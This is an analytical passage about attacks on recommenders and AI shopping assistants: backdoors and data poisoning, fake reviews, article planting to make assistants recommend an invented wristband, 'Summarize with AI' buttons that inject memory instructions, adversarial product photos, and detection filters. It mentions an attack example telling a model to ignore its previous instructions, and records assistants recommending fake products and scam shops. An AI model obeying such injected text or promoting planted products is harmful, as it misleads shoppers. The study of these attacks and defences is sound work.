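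The real gain may be larger than this comparison suggests, because the system may well rank obscure items below chance. Hao and colleagues don't report how often the targets reached the top without an attack. Many of the rival attacks on CDs got the target into the top 20 for less than 10% of users. The attack also clearly succeeded on musical instruments, though the best rival did well there too, with top-20 rates of 56% to 59%.

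Both parts of the attack mattered. In one version of the CD shop, the product reached the top 20 for 13% of users with the rewritten description and random fake behaviour, and for 7% with the original description and planned fake behaviour. Combining the rewritten description with the planned behaviour raised this to 37%.

The attack weakened with more users. When Hao and colleagues kept the same five fake accounts but raised the number of real users on the CD data from 100 to 500, the average top-20 rate fell from 46% to 12%. If the attack's success depends on the share of fake accounts, a 5% share in a shop with a million customers would mean 50,000 of them, and even 1% would mean 10,000.

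People would struggle to notice the rewritten descriptions. Twenty volunteers flagged 22% of them as manipulated, but they also flagged 19% of the originals. Automatic defences did better. The best of four, TrustRAG, works on the system's memory and cut the average top-20 rate on CDs from 46% to 14%. Fraudar, which examines customers' behaviour, cut it to 32%. These comparisons with the undefended system are only approximate, because the defences also change how the recommender works.

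### GuardAgent and honest-looking text

A shop could check every listing before the recommender reads it, instead of protecting the memory. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027), released in November 2026 ahead of a conference in February 2027, presents a detector that uses a language model with written rules about suspicious text. During training, the model compares manipulated titles with honest ones and revises the rules whenever it has made several mistakes. To check a new title, it applies the rules and looks at the three most similar training examples.

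The main test covered six older ways of manipulating a title, including typos, extra punctuation, swapped words, added praise and complete rewriting by ChatGPT. Half of the test titles were manipulated.

| Data | Manipulated titles caught | Honest titles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | 88% | 3% |
| Yelp businesses | 68% | 1% |

GuardAgent was worst at detecting swapped words. A title with "beginning" in place of "beginner" can still pass as normal, and business names on Yelp vary so much that almost any word might belong in one. The other detectors tested missed even more. One of them, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught only 2% of the manipulated Amazon titles.

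A real catalogue would probably contain far fewer manipulated titles than the test did, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. If 100 out of 100,000 listings were manipulated, GuardAgent would catch 88 at the Amazon rates but also flag about 3,000 legitimate listings, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions, but at these rates reviewers would spend nearly all their time clearing legitimate listings.

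The detector also caught every example of a newer attack called DrunkAgent, which wasn't in its training data, with almost no false alarms. But the example in the paper is easy to spot, with long rows of exclamation marks, a command for the model to ignore its previous instructions and a request for the top ranking.

Yang and colleagues didn't test GuardAgent on fake customers, on backdoors triggered by a mark in the title, or on the attacks by Zhao and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues. They also left out manipulated text that had failed to promote an item, so the test doesn't show how the detector handles such text.

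Attacks that rely on fake customers are likely to be the hardest for GuardAgent to detect. The new title for the eyebrow pencil has no typos, strange marks or exaggerated praise. The deception is in the 800 fake accounts, which a detector that reads only titles can't check. If GuardAgent were strict enough to flag such a title, it would also flag sellers who had simply improved their listings.

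## Why sellers manipulate rankings, and how they already do it

Sellers already use tactics similar to the fake accounts in these experiments. On Amazon and on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, they pay strangers to click on and buy their products. Consultants to Amazon sellers have also bribed Amazon staff. Nobody has reported a backdoor in any of these cases, but they show how much sellers value a better position and who might have the access to plant a backdoor.

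### What a high position is worth

Products at the top of a list sell more, partly because shops put better products there. Showing products in random order separates the effect of position from the effect of quality. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia from 2012 and 2013. Expedia had shuffled the hotels in about a third of these searches.

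In the shuffled lists, a hotel in the first five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one in 21st place or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. But shoppers who had clicked on a hotel were equally likely to book it whatever its position in the list.

Ursu also tested why people click less on hotels lower in the list. On many pages, Expedia placed advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels among the results, which pushed the hotels below them down without changing their order. Those hotels got fewer clicks, which suggests that people click less because looking further takes effort, rather than because they treat rank as a sign of quality. Ursu estimated the effect at $2.64 per place on average, and at $1.92 in the journal version of *The Power of Rankings*. Earlier studies without shuffled lists estimated it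 at as much as $35.

*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) used the same lists to find which hotels gain most from a higher position. Moving a typical hotel from the middle of the page to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points and its chance of a booking by 0.104 points. The average chances were 4.39% and 0.27%, so both increases were about 40% of the average. Moving up one place gained a cheap hotel about five times as many bookings as it gained an expensive one, and hotels that already appealed to shoppers also tended to gain more. So a seller with a decent, inexpensive red dress has more to gain from manipulation than one whose dress doesn't appeal to shoppers.

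These rates are too high for an ordinary shop, because the data includes only searches with at least one click and overrepresents those that ended in a booking. But it also covers only the first page of results, and a product that starts on the tenth page could gain much more by reaching the top.

Sellers can also buy a prominent place openly. Amazon earned $19.64 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 and $78.0 billion over twelve months, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026). These totals include display advertising and commercials on Prime Video, and Amazon doesn't publish the share that came from sponsored search results. Advertising is still a large expense for many sellers, and a free place at the top would reduce it.

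### The market for fake reviews

Some sellers buy reviews. Research assistants for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020, there were about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 review requests from sellers. The researchers followed about 1,500 of the products in these requests for nine months.

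Sellers usually pay for a five-star review by refunding the full price of the product. For about 15% of the products, they also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. The reviewer buys the product through Amazon as a normal customer would, so the review carries a "Verified Purchase" label. The seller receives the proceeds of that sale, so the review costs them roughly what they spend on making and shipping the product, plus Amazon's fees.

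After recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the products still ranked higher in keyword searches more than four weeks later. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He and colleagues' short summary of the work, reports that sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week. Paid reviewers probably bought some of the extra units themselves, and many sellers cut prices or advertised more at the same time.

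To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little or no benefit from the reviews, so their products served as the comparison group. Sellers in both groups had paid people to buy their products, so the comparison should largely cancel out the effect of those purchases. Fake reviews improved a product's sales rank, its place among Amazon's bestsellers, by about 16%. A product ranked 22,000th, roughly typical of the sample, would climb to about 18,500th.

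When sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell, and over eight weeks the average rating dropped from 4.4 stars to 4.1 as one-star reviews became more common. He and colleagues conclude that most of these products were of low quality and that the reviews misled buyers. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the products' reviews, but only after an average of more than 100 days, long after the sellers had benefited.

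### Paid searches that end in a purchase

The Facebook recruiters usually tell reviewers to search for certain keywords, find the product by its title or photograph, and buy it. They rarely send a link, because Amazon might detect it. Searching first makes the purchase look natural and leaves a record that connects the keywords to the product.

Sellers in China have paid people to make fake purchases on a large scale. *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* describes the online markets where sellers hire these workers. The researchers joined one of these markets as workers and in two months identified 11,000 merchants who were faking sales, 4,000 of them on Taobao, as Digital Commerce 360 reported. The merchandise was worth $3.45 million in total, and these merchants' ratings rose ten times as fast as other merchants'. Half of them had opened their shops within the previous 18 months, so many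 were probably trying to make up for having no sales history.

Workers hired to boost a product's ranking don't always have to buy it. *Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* describes campaigns in which workers search for an item, browse, click on it and add it to their favourites. Sellers pay for this because many shopping search engines use the number of favourites to rank products.

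Whether such activity poisons a model depends on how the shop uses the records. If the shop counts recent sales or favourites, the fake ones raise the product's score until they are too old to count. But if the shop uses a retriever like Target's, a seller can poison the training data without knowing it, because someone paid to search for "red dress" and buy a particular dress adds a false pair to that data, provided the pair gets through the filters.

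Reviews work differently because a five-star rating changes the product information that the ranking system receives, which is closer to index manipulation. One paid order can affect both the logs, through the search and purchase, and the listing, through the review. He and colleagues therefore can't show how much of the better search position came from ratings, from sales or from anything a model had learned. They attribute it to higher ratings and more reviews.

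Targeting a common word this way would be expensive. At $10 per fake purchase, the 120,000 false "red" pairs in the earlier example would cost $1.2 million.

### Riding on a popular product

Other sellers target recommendations. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a fraud it calls "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks create a false connection between a popular product and a poor one. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included Alibaba staff, describes this fraud as common on Taobao.

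In their example, three fraudsters each click on several popular products and on the one they want to promote, as the fake visitors did to link the milk frother to the kettle. When a recommender trains on the click records, the fraudsters' clicks become poisoned training examples, and the popular products act much like triggers.

Yu and colleagues tested a fraud detector on about 3.1 million links between Taobao customers and products. Experts had labelled 0.62% of the links (about 19,000) as fraudulent and 3.53% as legitimate. The rest had no labels, so the data doesn't show how common the fraud is.

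The detector looks for groups of customers with similar behaviour and also uses other information about customers and products. On the Taobao data, it caught 98% of the labelled fake links, and 93% of its warnings were correct. On a second dataset from a public competition, it caught 88%, but only 62% of its warnings were correct. A much simpler rule, which flags links between very active customers and much-clicked products, caught 78% of the fake links in the Taobao data, and 84% of its warnings were correct. This suggests that hired workers who all click on the same few products are fairly easy to detect.

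Detecting fake links across a whole marketplace would be harder. Fake links made up about 15% of the labelled Taobao links, and the labelled honest ones included easy cases, such as customers with only one link. If only 1% of all links were fake and the detector made errors at the same rates, more than half of its warnings would be wrong. The simple rule also misses fraud that involves unpopular products, so a seller might avoid detection by faking links to a less popular product.

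In January 2026, researchers proposed a method that detects fake orders and corrects their effect on a recommender while keeping the records that are still useful (gentic.news, *New research proposes DITaR method*).

### Bribes for Amazon staff

The strongest backdoors need someone inside the company. In September 2020, US prosecutors charged six people over bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees*, 2020). Most of the defendants were consultants to Amazon sellers. According to the indictment, the bribes totaled more than $100,000 and the competitive benefit was more than $100 million. The larger figure reflects sales of products and merchants that the insiders had helped reinstate, so the profit was much smaller.

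One of the six, Nishad Kunju, had taken bribes as a seller-support worker in Hyderabad before he became a consultant and bribed his former colleagues. The insiders restored listings that Amazon had suspended, including supplements that had prompted safety complaints and electronics flagged as flammable. They also suspended competitors' accounts and passed on confidential information about Amazon's search and review algorithms. The consultants used some of this information to flood competing products with fake negative reviews.

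The IRS, the US tax authority, reported in *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023) that the five US defendants were sentenced between February 2022 and September 2023. Hadis Nuhanovic got 20 months in prison, Joseph Nilsen 18 and Rohit Kadimisetty 10. Ephraim Rosenberg and Kristen Leccese got probation with a period of home confinement. Four of the five also had to pay fines of $4,000 to $100,000, and Nuhanovic forfeited $100,000. Kunju was still a fugitive in September 2023. According to the IRS, the defendants who had attacked other sellers received the heavier sentences.

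The scheme ran for more than three years. The IRS noted that Kadimisetty left it in late 2018, after Amazon had fired several of his insider contacts in India for misconduct. Amazon (2020) says it supported the investigation.

None of the charges concerned training data or changes to a ranking model. Seller-support staff can restore a listing, but they probably can't relabel the examples a search model learns from. Far fewer people have that access. Still, the consultants found at least ten people at one company who would take money to help a seller, and several of them disclosed information about search. A consultant who wanted a backdoor would need only one such person on a team that can change the training data.

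### Amazon's own brands in India

A shop may also want to promote its own products. In October 2021, Reuters published an investigation based on thousands of pages of internal Amazon documents. Kalra and Stecklow's *Amazon accused of copying products and rigging search results* reported that the company had run a systematic campaign in India to copy other companies' products and manipulate search results in favour of its own product lines. The same report, carried by The Wire as *Amazon copied products and rigged search results to promote its own brands*, says that Amazon's private-brands team secretly used internal data from the sales site to choose what to copy.

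Amazon has denied such accusations. It told the US House Judiciary Committee in November 2021 that the reports came from "key misunderstandings and speculation", and its lawyers later said the company had carried out several internal investigations. The committee called the denials conclusory, meaning Amazon had not backed them up.

The Reuters report doesn't describe a poisoned model. A backdoor would leave no ranking rule for an investigator to read, but staff would still have to discuss the plan, and they might do so in emails like those Reuters examined.

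### Would a backdoor pay?

A rough calculation shows when a seller might choose a backdoor over advertising or fake reviews. If $N$ is the number of searches that contain the trigger, $a$ the added sales per search, $m$ the profit margin on each sale, $C$ the cost, $q$ the chance of discovery and $F$ the penalty, the expected profit is

$$\text{profit}=N\,a\,m-C-q\,F$$

All the inputs in this example are invented. A red dress sells for $40, and the seller's margin is $15. The shop receives 500,000 searches a month that contain "red", and a bribed insider plants a backdoor that lasts six months, so $N$ is 3 million. The better position adds one sale per 1,000 searches, about the same as the gain in bookings when a hotel moved from the middle of Expedia's page to the top. The bribe is $15,000, and there is a 10% chance of discovery, which would bring a $100,000 penalty.

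The seller could instead get the same 3,000 sales through advertisements at 60 cents a click, with 20 clicks per sale. Or the seller could buy 100 fake reviews and gain 300 genuine sales before the effect fades. Each review would cost $25, which is the $40 refund to the reviewer minus the seller's margin on the product. There is a 20% chance that the fake reviews would be discovered, and the seller would then face a $5,000 penalty.

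| | Backdoor | Advertisements | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added sales | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Margin on added sales | $45,000 | $45,000 | $4,500 |
| Cost | $15,000 | $36,000 | $2,500 |
| Expected penalty | $10,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit | $20,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |

The backdoor costs half a cent per search, compared with 1.2 cents for the advertisements, and shoppers see no "sponsored" label. The bribe could stay the same with ten times as many searches, while the margin on added sales would rise to $450,000. An insider could spread the cost further by selling promotion to several merchants, as the consultants in the bribery case did with their contacts.

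But the profit depends on several assumptions. If the shop retrained on clean data after two months, the seller would earn only $15,000 from the added sales, just enough to cover the bribe, and would still risk a penalty. If the position added half as many sales per search, the seller should expect to lose $2,500. Advertising would be the better choice if the chance of discovery exceeded 21%. And $100,000 is a low figure for a penalty that might include prison. A seller who would pay $500,000 to avoid that outcome should expect to lose $20,000 on the backdoor.

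Advertising is also easier to control. The seller can stop it in a day or switch to a new dress, whereas a backdoor tied to one dress is useless once that dress sells out. Fake reviews bring in the least in this example, but they cost little and anyone with a Facebook account can arrange them. A backdoor requires a willing insider with access to the training, and most sellers will never meet one. That probably explains why fake reviews are common while nobody has documented a backdoor at a shop, though backdoors would also be much harder to document.

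Even if a backdoor is hard to find in the model's parameters, an investigator can identify the seller who profits from it by checking whose sales from searches for "red" suddenly rose, and can then look for payments to staff. This evidence could still mislead. Some of the consultants in the bribery case sabotaged rival listings, and someone might similarly promote a competitor's dress so crudely that the shop bans the competitor.

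## Campaigns to steer AI shopping advice in 2026

AI assistants often search the web before they answer a shopping question, so a seller can try to influence the answer by publishing a web page, which is much easier than bribing an engineer to plant a backdoor. Two cases in early 2026 showed how businesses exploit this. In the first, a television programme planted articles about a product that didn't exist, and assistants recommended it. In the second, companies tried to make assistants remember them as trustworthy. People call both "poisoning", though neither changes what a model learned in training.

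### An invented wristband

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV airs a consumer-rights programme every 15 March. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* reprints CCTV's account of the 2026 edition, in which a man from the marketing industry made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. He gave it absurd features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life.

To promote the wristband, he used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a generative engine optimization (GEO) program he had already bought on an online marketplace. The program wrote more than ten articles praising the wristband, with made-up customer feedback and a score that placed it first in the industry. It posted two of them on accounts he had prepared.

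Two hours later, he asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The answer was based on an article he had posted that morning. It included the invented features and described the wristband as suitable for older people and health enthusiasts.

Nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so a search for the name could find only his articles. In a harder second test, he posted eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review" over three days, then asked AI models for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product. The planted articles had to compete with pages about real wristbands, but two models still put the Apollo-9 high on their lists.

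CCTV didn't name the models or report how many others the man had tried, how often he asked or how long the recommendations lasted, so the demonstration gives no success rate. One answer is weak evidence because AI models' answers vary so much. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that when the marketing agency Fractl asked the same question twice, about half of the suggested brands changed. Fractl also got AI models to recommend a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs.

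*How easy is it to game AI search results?* (Marketplace, 2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. But planting content doesn't always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly had no effect. The made-up concept had no competing pages, which may explain the difference.

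### What the trade charges

The operator of the Liqing software told CCTV that websites charge a few dozen yuan to publish an article, and that some publish hundreds a day. At 50 yuan each, the eleven Apollo-9 articles would have cost 550 yuan, or less than $80. The man in the demonstration used his own accounts, so he may have paid less, not counting the software.

Agencies charge clients much more. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* gives a going rate of several thousand to more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for getting a product mentioned in answers from the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. One agency head told CCTV that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform, but this was a sales pitch that CCTV didn't test.

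Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes how agencies work. They agree with the client on which assistants to target and which questions shoppers are likely to ask, then write and place the articles. Paid news sites cost more than ordinary accounts on big portals, but AI models give them more weight. The portal accounts accept material that a news site would reject. The agency asks the assistants the same questions before and after the articles are placed, and considers the job basically done if the brand now appears. Because the brands in an answer vary so much between attempts, some clients may be paying for a mention they would have got anyway.

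Many of the clients are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns. Sellers of health products, cosmetics and specialised appliances are also keen to use these services, because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards. In one case, an obscure liquor brand placed articles on small websites, and the articles ranked it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous liquor brands. Several AI platforms then listed it among the country's top ten.

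In a fuller version of the interview, Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, the software's operator admits that the practice is bad but says every merchant likes it and hopes to be the only one doing it. He also says a company that can't improve its own position can pay to smear a rival.

The consultancy Analysys, in *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), put the Chinese GEO market at 250 million yuan and forecast 3 billion for 2026 and 9 billion for 2027. These figures cover honest work as well as fraud. The forecasts date from January, before the programme. Analysys also advises companies on choosing a GEO supplier, so it has some interest in the market growing.

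### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies were using these buttons to add a second request, which told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations.

This can work because many assistants keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saves the instruction as a user preference, it may favour the company weeks later, after the user has forgotten the button.

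Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most extreme prompts were designed to store a whole sales pitch in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers promote them as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

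Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking such a button is hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The researchers call the technique widespread, but they don't report how many ordinary summary links they saw, so the 31 companies could be a large or tiny share of those using summary buttons.

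### Why neither case is poisoned training

China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) compares the Chinese term "AI poisoning", used for cases like the Apollo-9, with Microsoft's "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The names are similar, but the two methods interfere in different places. An assistant's answer depends on several inputs:

$$\text{answer}=f_\theta(q,\,D,\,M)$$

Here $q$ is the shopper's question, $D$ is the set of pages the search returns, $M$ is what the assistant has stored about the user, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters learned in training. The man on CCTV changed $D$, which is index manipulation. The companies in Microsoft's report tried to change $M$ through a form of prompt injection, whereas data poisoning changes $\theta$.

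Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, made the same distinction in comments to Beijing Youth Daily. He advised first asking whether the problem arose during training or later, while the model was gathering material and carrying out a task. He compared planting articles to giving the model a doctored reference room, and said the word "brainwashing" should be in quotation marks.

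The timing supports this reading of the Apollo-9 case, because the answer drew on an article from the same morning and nobody trains and releases a new model within two hours. The agency head's complaint to CCTV also supports it. He said his company has to keep publishing to hold a client's position because the platforms change their algorithms every week. A preference learned in training wouldn't need constant publishing to maintain it.

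The blogger aritang reports that assistants now describe the Apollo-9 as the fake product from the television programme, because coverage of the scandal dominates the search results. The blogger also reports that a video maker repeated the trick with a different fake product the day after the broadcast, and that AI models again treated the product as real. A personal blog is a weak source, but its account is what one would expect if the models had learned nothing from either episode.

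The memory case is even narrower. A saved instruction affects one user's assistant, and that user can delete it.

Planted pages can still reach $\theta$ if they end up in a later model's training data. Lian warns of "synthetic consensus": AI-written articles go online, later models retrieve them, cite them and train on them, and a claim with one origin appears to have many independent sources. Eleven articles would probably make no difference to a model trained on a trillion words. A long campaign for one brand might, since experiments have planted product preferences in pre-training, though later fine-tuning removed much of the effect. The training data of a model trained on today's web would also include the many reports that the Apollo-9 is a hoax, but there would be no such reports to counter a campaign that nobody has exposed.

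### How far a rewritten listing climbs

The demonstrations show that planted content can work, but only controlled experiments can show how well. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of changing a product's description to make a language model rank it higher.

In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju had already raised products in a language model's ranking by adding computed strings of text. Pfrommer and colleagues showed that attacks found by trial and error also worked on commercial AI search engines, and Nestaas and colleagues made commercial search assistants promote one seller and discredit its competitors. But researchers usually tested each method with their own prompts and scoring, which can exaggerate the results. When Nimase and colleagues re-scored the texts from one earlier method using the same rules they applied to other methods, the method's average gain fell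 by four fifths.

In their main test, a language model received a request such as "I am looking for a blender" and a list of up to ten items with descriptions, and put the items in order. The attacker could change only the target's description. Nimase and colleagues used each of 729 items as the target in turn and shuffled every list ten times, because language models favour certain positions. With $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$ for the target's median rank and $L$ for the length of the list, they scored each method by

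$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

A gain of 1 means a move from last place to first. The table converts the gains into places in a list of ten. The last column shows what is left after two filters remove suspicious descriptions. One filter uses a list of promotional words, and the other uses a second language model to judge whether a text is meant to influence a ranking.

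| Method | Places gained | Targets moved into first place | Places gained after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error against the ranking model | 1.6 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Rewriting in all styles at once | 1.1 | 22% | 0.1 |
| Adding quotations | 0.9 | 15% | 0.1 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 | 9% | 0.4 |
| Adding a summary for AI readers | 0.7 | 15% | 0.4 |
| One persuasive addition, written blind | 0.5 | 7% | 0.3 |
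| String computed from the model's parameters | 0.3 | 10% | 0.0 |

The attacker with the most access did worst because the computed strings depend on the exact prompt used to create them, and the shop's prompt was different. Fluent sales copy carried over much better. Trial and error gained the most because it was the only method that could test its attempts on the live system. It needed an average of only 74 responses from the ranking model per product, so a patient seller could do much the same by hand.

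A gain of one or two places in a list of ten is small compared with the effect of a backdoor that puts its target first for nearly every triggered query. But the seller needs no access to the model's training, and moving a fifth of products into first place is still valuable. The results also depend on the model, and no method gained as much as one place on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of the four to manipulate.

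These models are small or old, and the item was always on the list, which a real search wouldn't guarantee. The experiment also doesn't separate honest edits from dishonest ones. The rewriting model was told to add features such as statistics and quotations, and it presumably had to make them up if the original description didn't contain them.

### Altered product photographs

Altered product photographs can also mislead assistants that process images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made changes so slight that a shopper would see the same product, but an AI model identified a different one.

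The researchers adjusted the photograph's pixels until several public CLIP models gave it an embedding close to that of another picture. In most tests, they changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%. The altered pictures also fooled commercial models whose internals the researchers had never seen. The attack required no poisoning because these models had learned to represent pictures in ways similar enough to CLIP's for the same changes to work.

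In one test, the researchers showed AI models a $50 watch next to a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all of the models recommended the Casio. After the researchers altered the photograph of the $50 watch so that the models would process it as similar to a $10,000 Rolex, all of them recommended the $50 watch. In another test, the researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with an altered picture of a candy watch. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in AI agent, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors.

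The method can also harm a rival. All six models chose an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung, but most switched when the researchers altered the Apple picture to resemble a toy. On a real marketplace, sellers would have to get the altered picture into the rival's listing, which is harder than changing their own listing.

The researchers give no success rates for these shopping tests, which are demonstrations. Success varied widely in larger tests of other uses, such as making a model mistake one celebrity for another. Visible text makes the attack harder because models read it, so a box with a large brand name is a poor target. A model that gives a detailed answer may also reveal the manipulation, as Grok did when it recommended worn-out shoes and called them Air Jordans. A shop that already has the brand and price from the listing could check them against the model's description of the image.

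### What one sentence is worth

A seller can also influence an assistant with a plain claim in the listing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much more a shopper would pay as a result.

They showed an AI model two closely matched products, such as two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one. Then they raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. With $S(g)$ for the share of choices it wins at a price premium $g$, the sentence is worth

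$$g^*=\inf\{g : S(g)\le \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

that is, the smallest premium that cancels its effect. The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models and alternated which product came first, because the models tended to pick the first one they read. The table shows the premium for headphones on three of the models.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
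| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 product. The low-stock warning was worth almost nothing, although GPT-4o chose the product with that warning 95% of the time when prices were equal. Testing only at equal prices would therefore make a weak claim look strong. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from relevant experts was worth 22%, compared with about 2% for one from audio experts.

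Claude Sonnet responded to the claims despite its low figures. At equal prices it usually preferred the product recommended by experts, but it lost that preference as soon as the product cost a little more. Newer models may behave differently, and a real shopping agent would also see reviews and other products.

The experiment assumes every claim is true, and a true claim of "100,000 customers" is some reason to prefer a product. But false claims are easy to write, and a model can't check them from the listing alone. The Apollo-9 articles consisted of expert reviews, rankings and customer feedback, so they supplied many endorsements of the kinds that influenced GPT-4o most.

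### Promises to filter

On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek opened its search engine to outside developers. Xun Kong (2026) reports in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that DeepSeek promised to filter out cheating by search optimizers, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text, but adds that announcing a filter doesn't mean it can recognise every manipulation.

DeepSeek also grades its sources. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily in June that DeepSeek relies mainly on government sites, registered company sites, authoritative institutions and central media. It treats licensed local and trade media as supporting sources, and accounts without a news licence as high-risk. This grading should stop a campaign like the Apollo-9 one if the articles appear only on unlicensed accounts. It is less effective against agencies that buy space on licensed news sites, as some already do.

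The grading may also be cruder than reported. Southern (2026), in *DeepSeek Opens Its In-House Search Engine To Developers*, describes an authority tier for each page, but Mohanadasan (2026), in *I tested DeepSeek’s new search API*, found that the score behaved as if it belonged to the whole website. If so, a planted article on a respected site would get that site's score, while an honest small site would start with the lowest. Mohanadasan runs a search-marketing business, spent eight cents on the test and saw all of his own pages get the lowest score, so the finding needs a larger test by someone more neutral. Nobody seems to have repeated the wristband experiment against the new filter.

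Microsoft's defences for its assistant, Copilot, include blocking known injection patterns, separating a user's instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete what the assistant remembers. Separation seems least effective against the summary buttons, because the hidden request arrives in the box where the user types. Microsoft also advises companies to search their email for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search would find the prompts Microsoft described, but a marketer could easily choose other words. Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts any of these measures stop.

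The best figures on filtering come from Nimase and colleagues. They set the judging model to flag 6% of the original descriptions. At that setting, it flagged about three quarters of the texts with added quotations or statistics but only 10% of those in an authoritative tone. Most of the texts it flagged had failed to promote the product, and for three kinds of rewriting, it missed over 90% of the texts that took a product to first place.

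The word list caught a different set, so using both filters worked much better, as the table above shows, but together they flagged 10% of the original descriptions. A shop with 100,000 listings would end up checking or wrongly rejecting about 10,000 sellers' texts. The settings also don't carry over well between catalogues. A threshold meant to flag 5% of originals flagged 43% in a dataset it hadn't been tuned on. A third filter, for unnatural text, caught only the computed strings, which hardly worked anyway.

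### The case for honest optimization

People in the GEO trade argue that their work can give assistants better information. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) also recognises a benign form of GEO. An assistant can't recommend a good product if the maker's website doesn't explain what it does, or gives a different battery life from the press release. Supporters of "white-hat" GEO want companies to publish test reports, patents and consistent specifications, and to leave out anything false.

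This is a good argument for publishing accurate facts, since a shopper who asks about battery life is better off if the figure is easy to find. It is a weaker argument for the trade's other methods. In the GEO-Bench tests, changing only the tone moved products up, though the products were no better. If every seller pays to adopt the same tone, the advantage should largely cancel out.

An "expert review" written by the seller can mislead even if all its specifications are accurate, because the assistant counts it as an independent opinion. A filter that checks facts will miss that the text is dishonest about who wrote it.

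### Risky shops without a known campaign

Bad shopping advice isn't always the result of manipulation. In November 2026, the company Podqi published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the total as 6,795 answers. Some included shops that impersonated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold counterfeits. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that such shops appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of those answers, 57% recommended the shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

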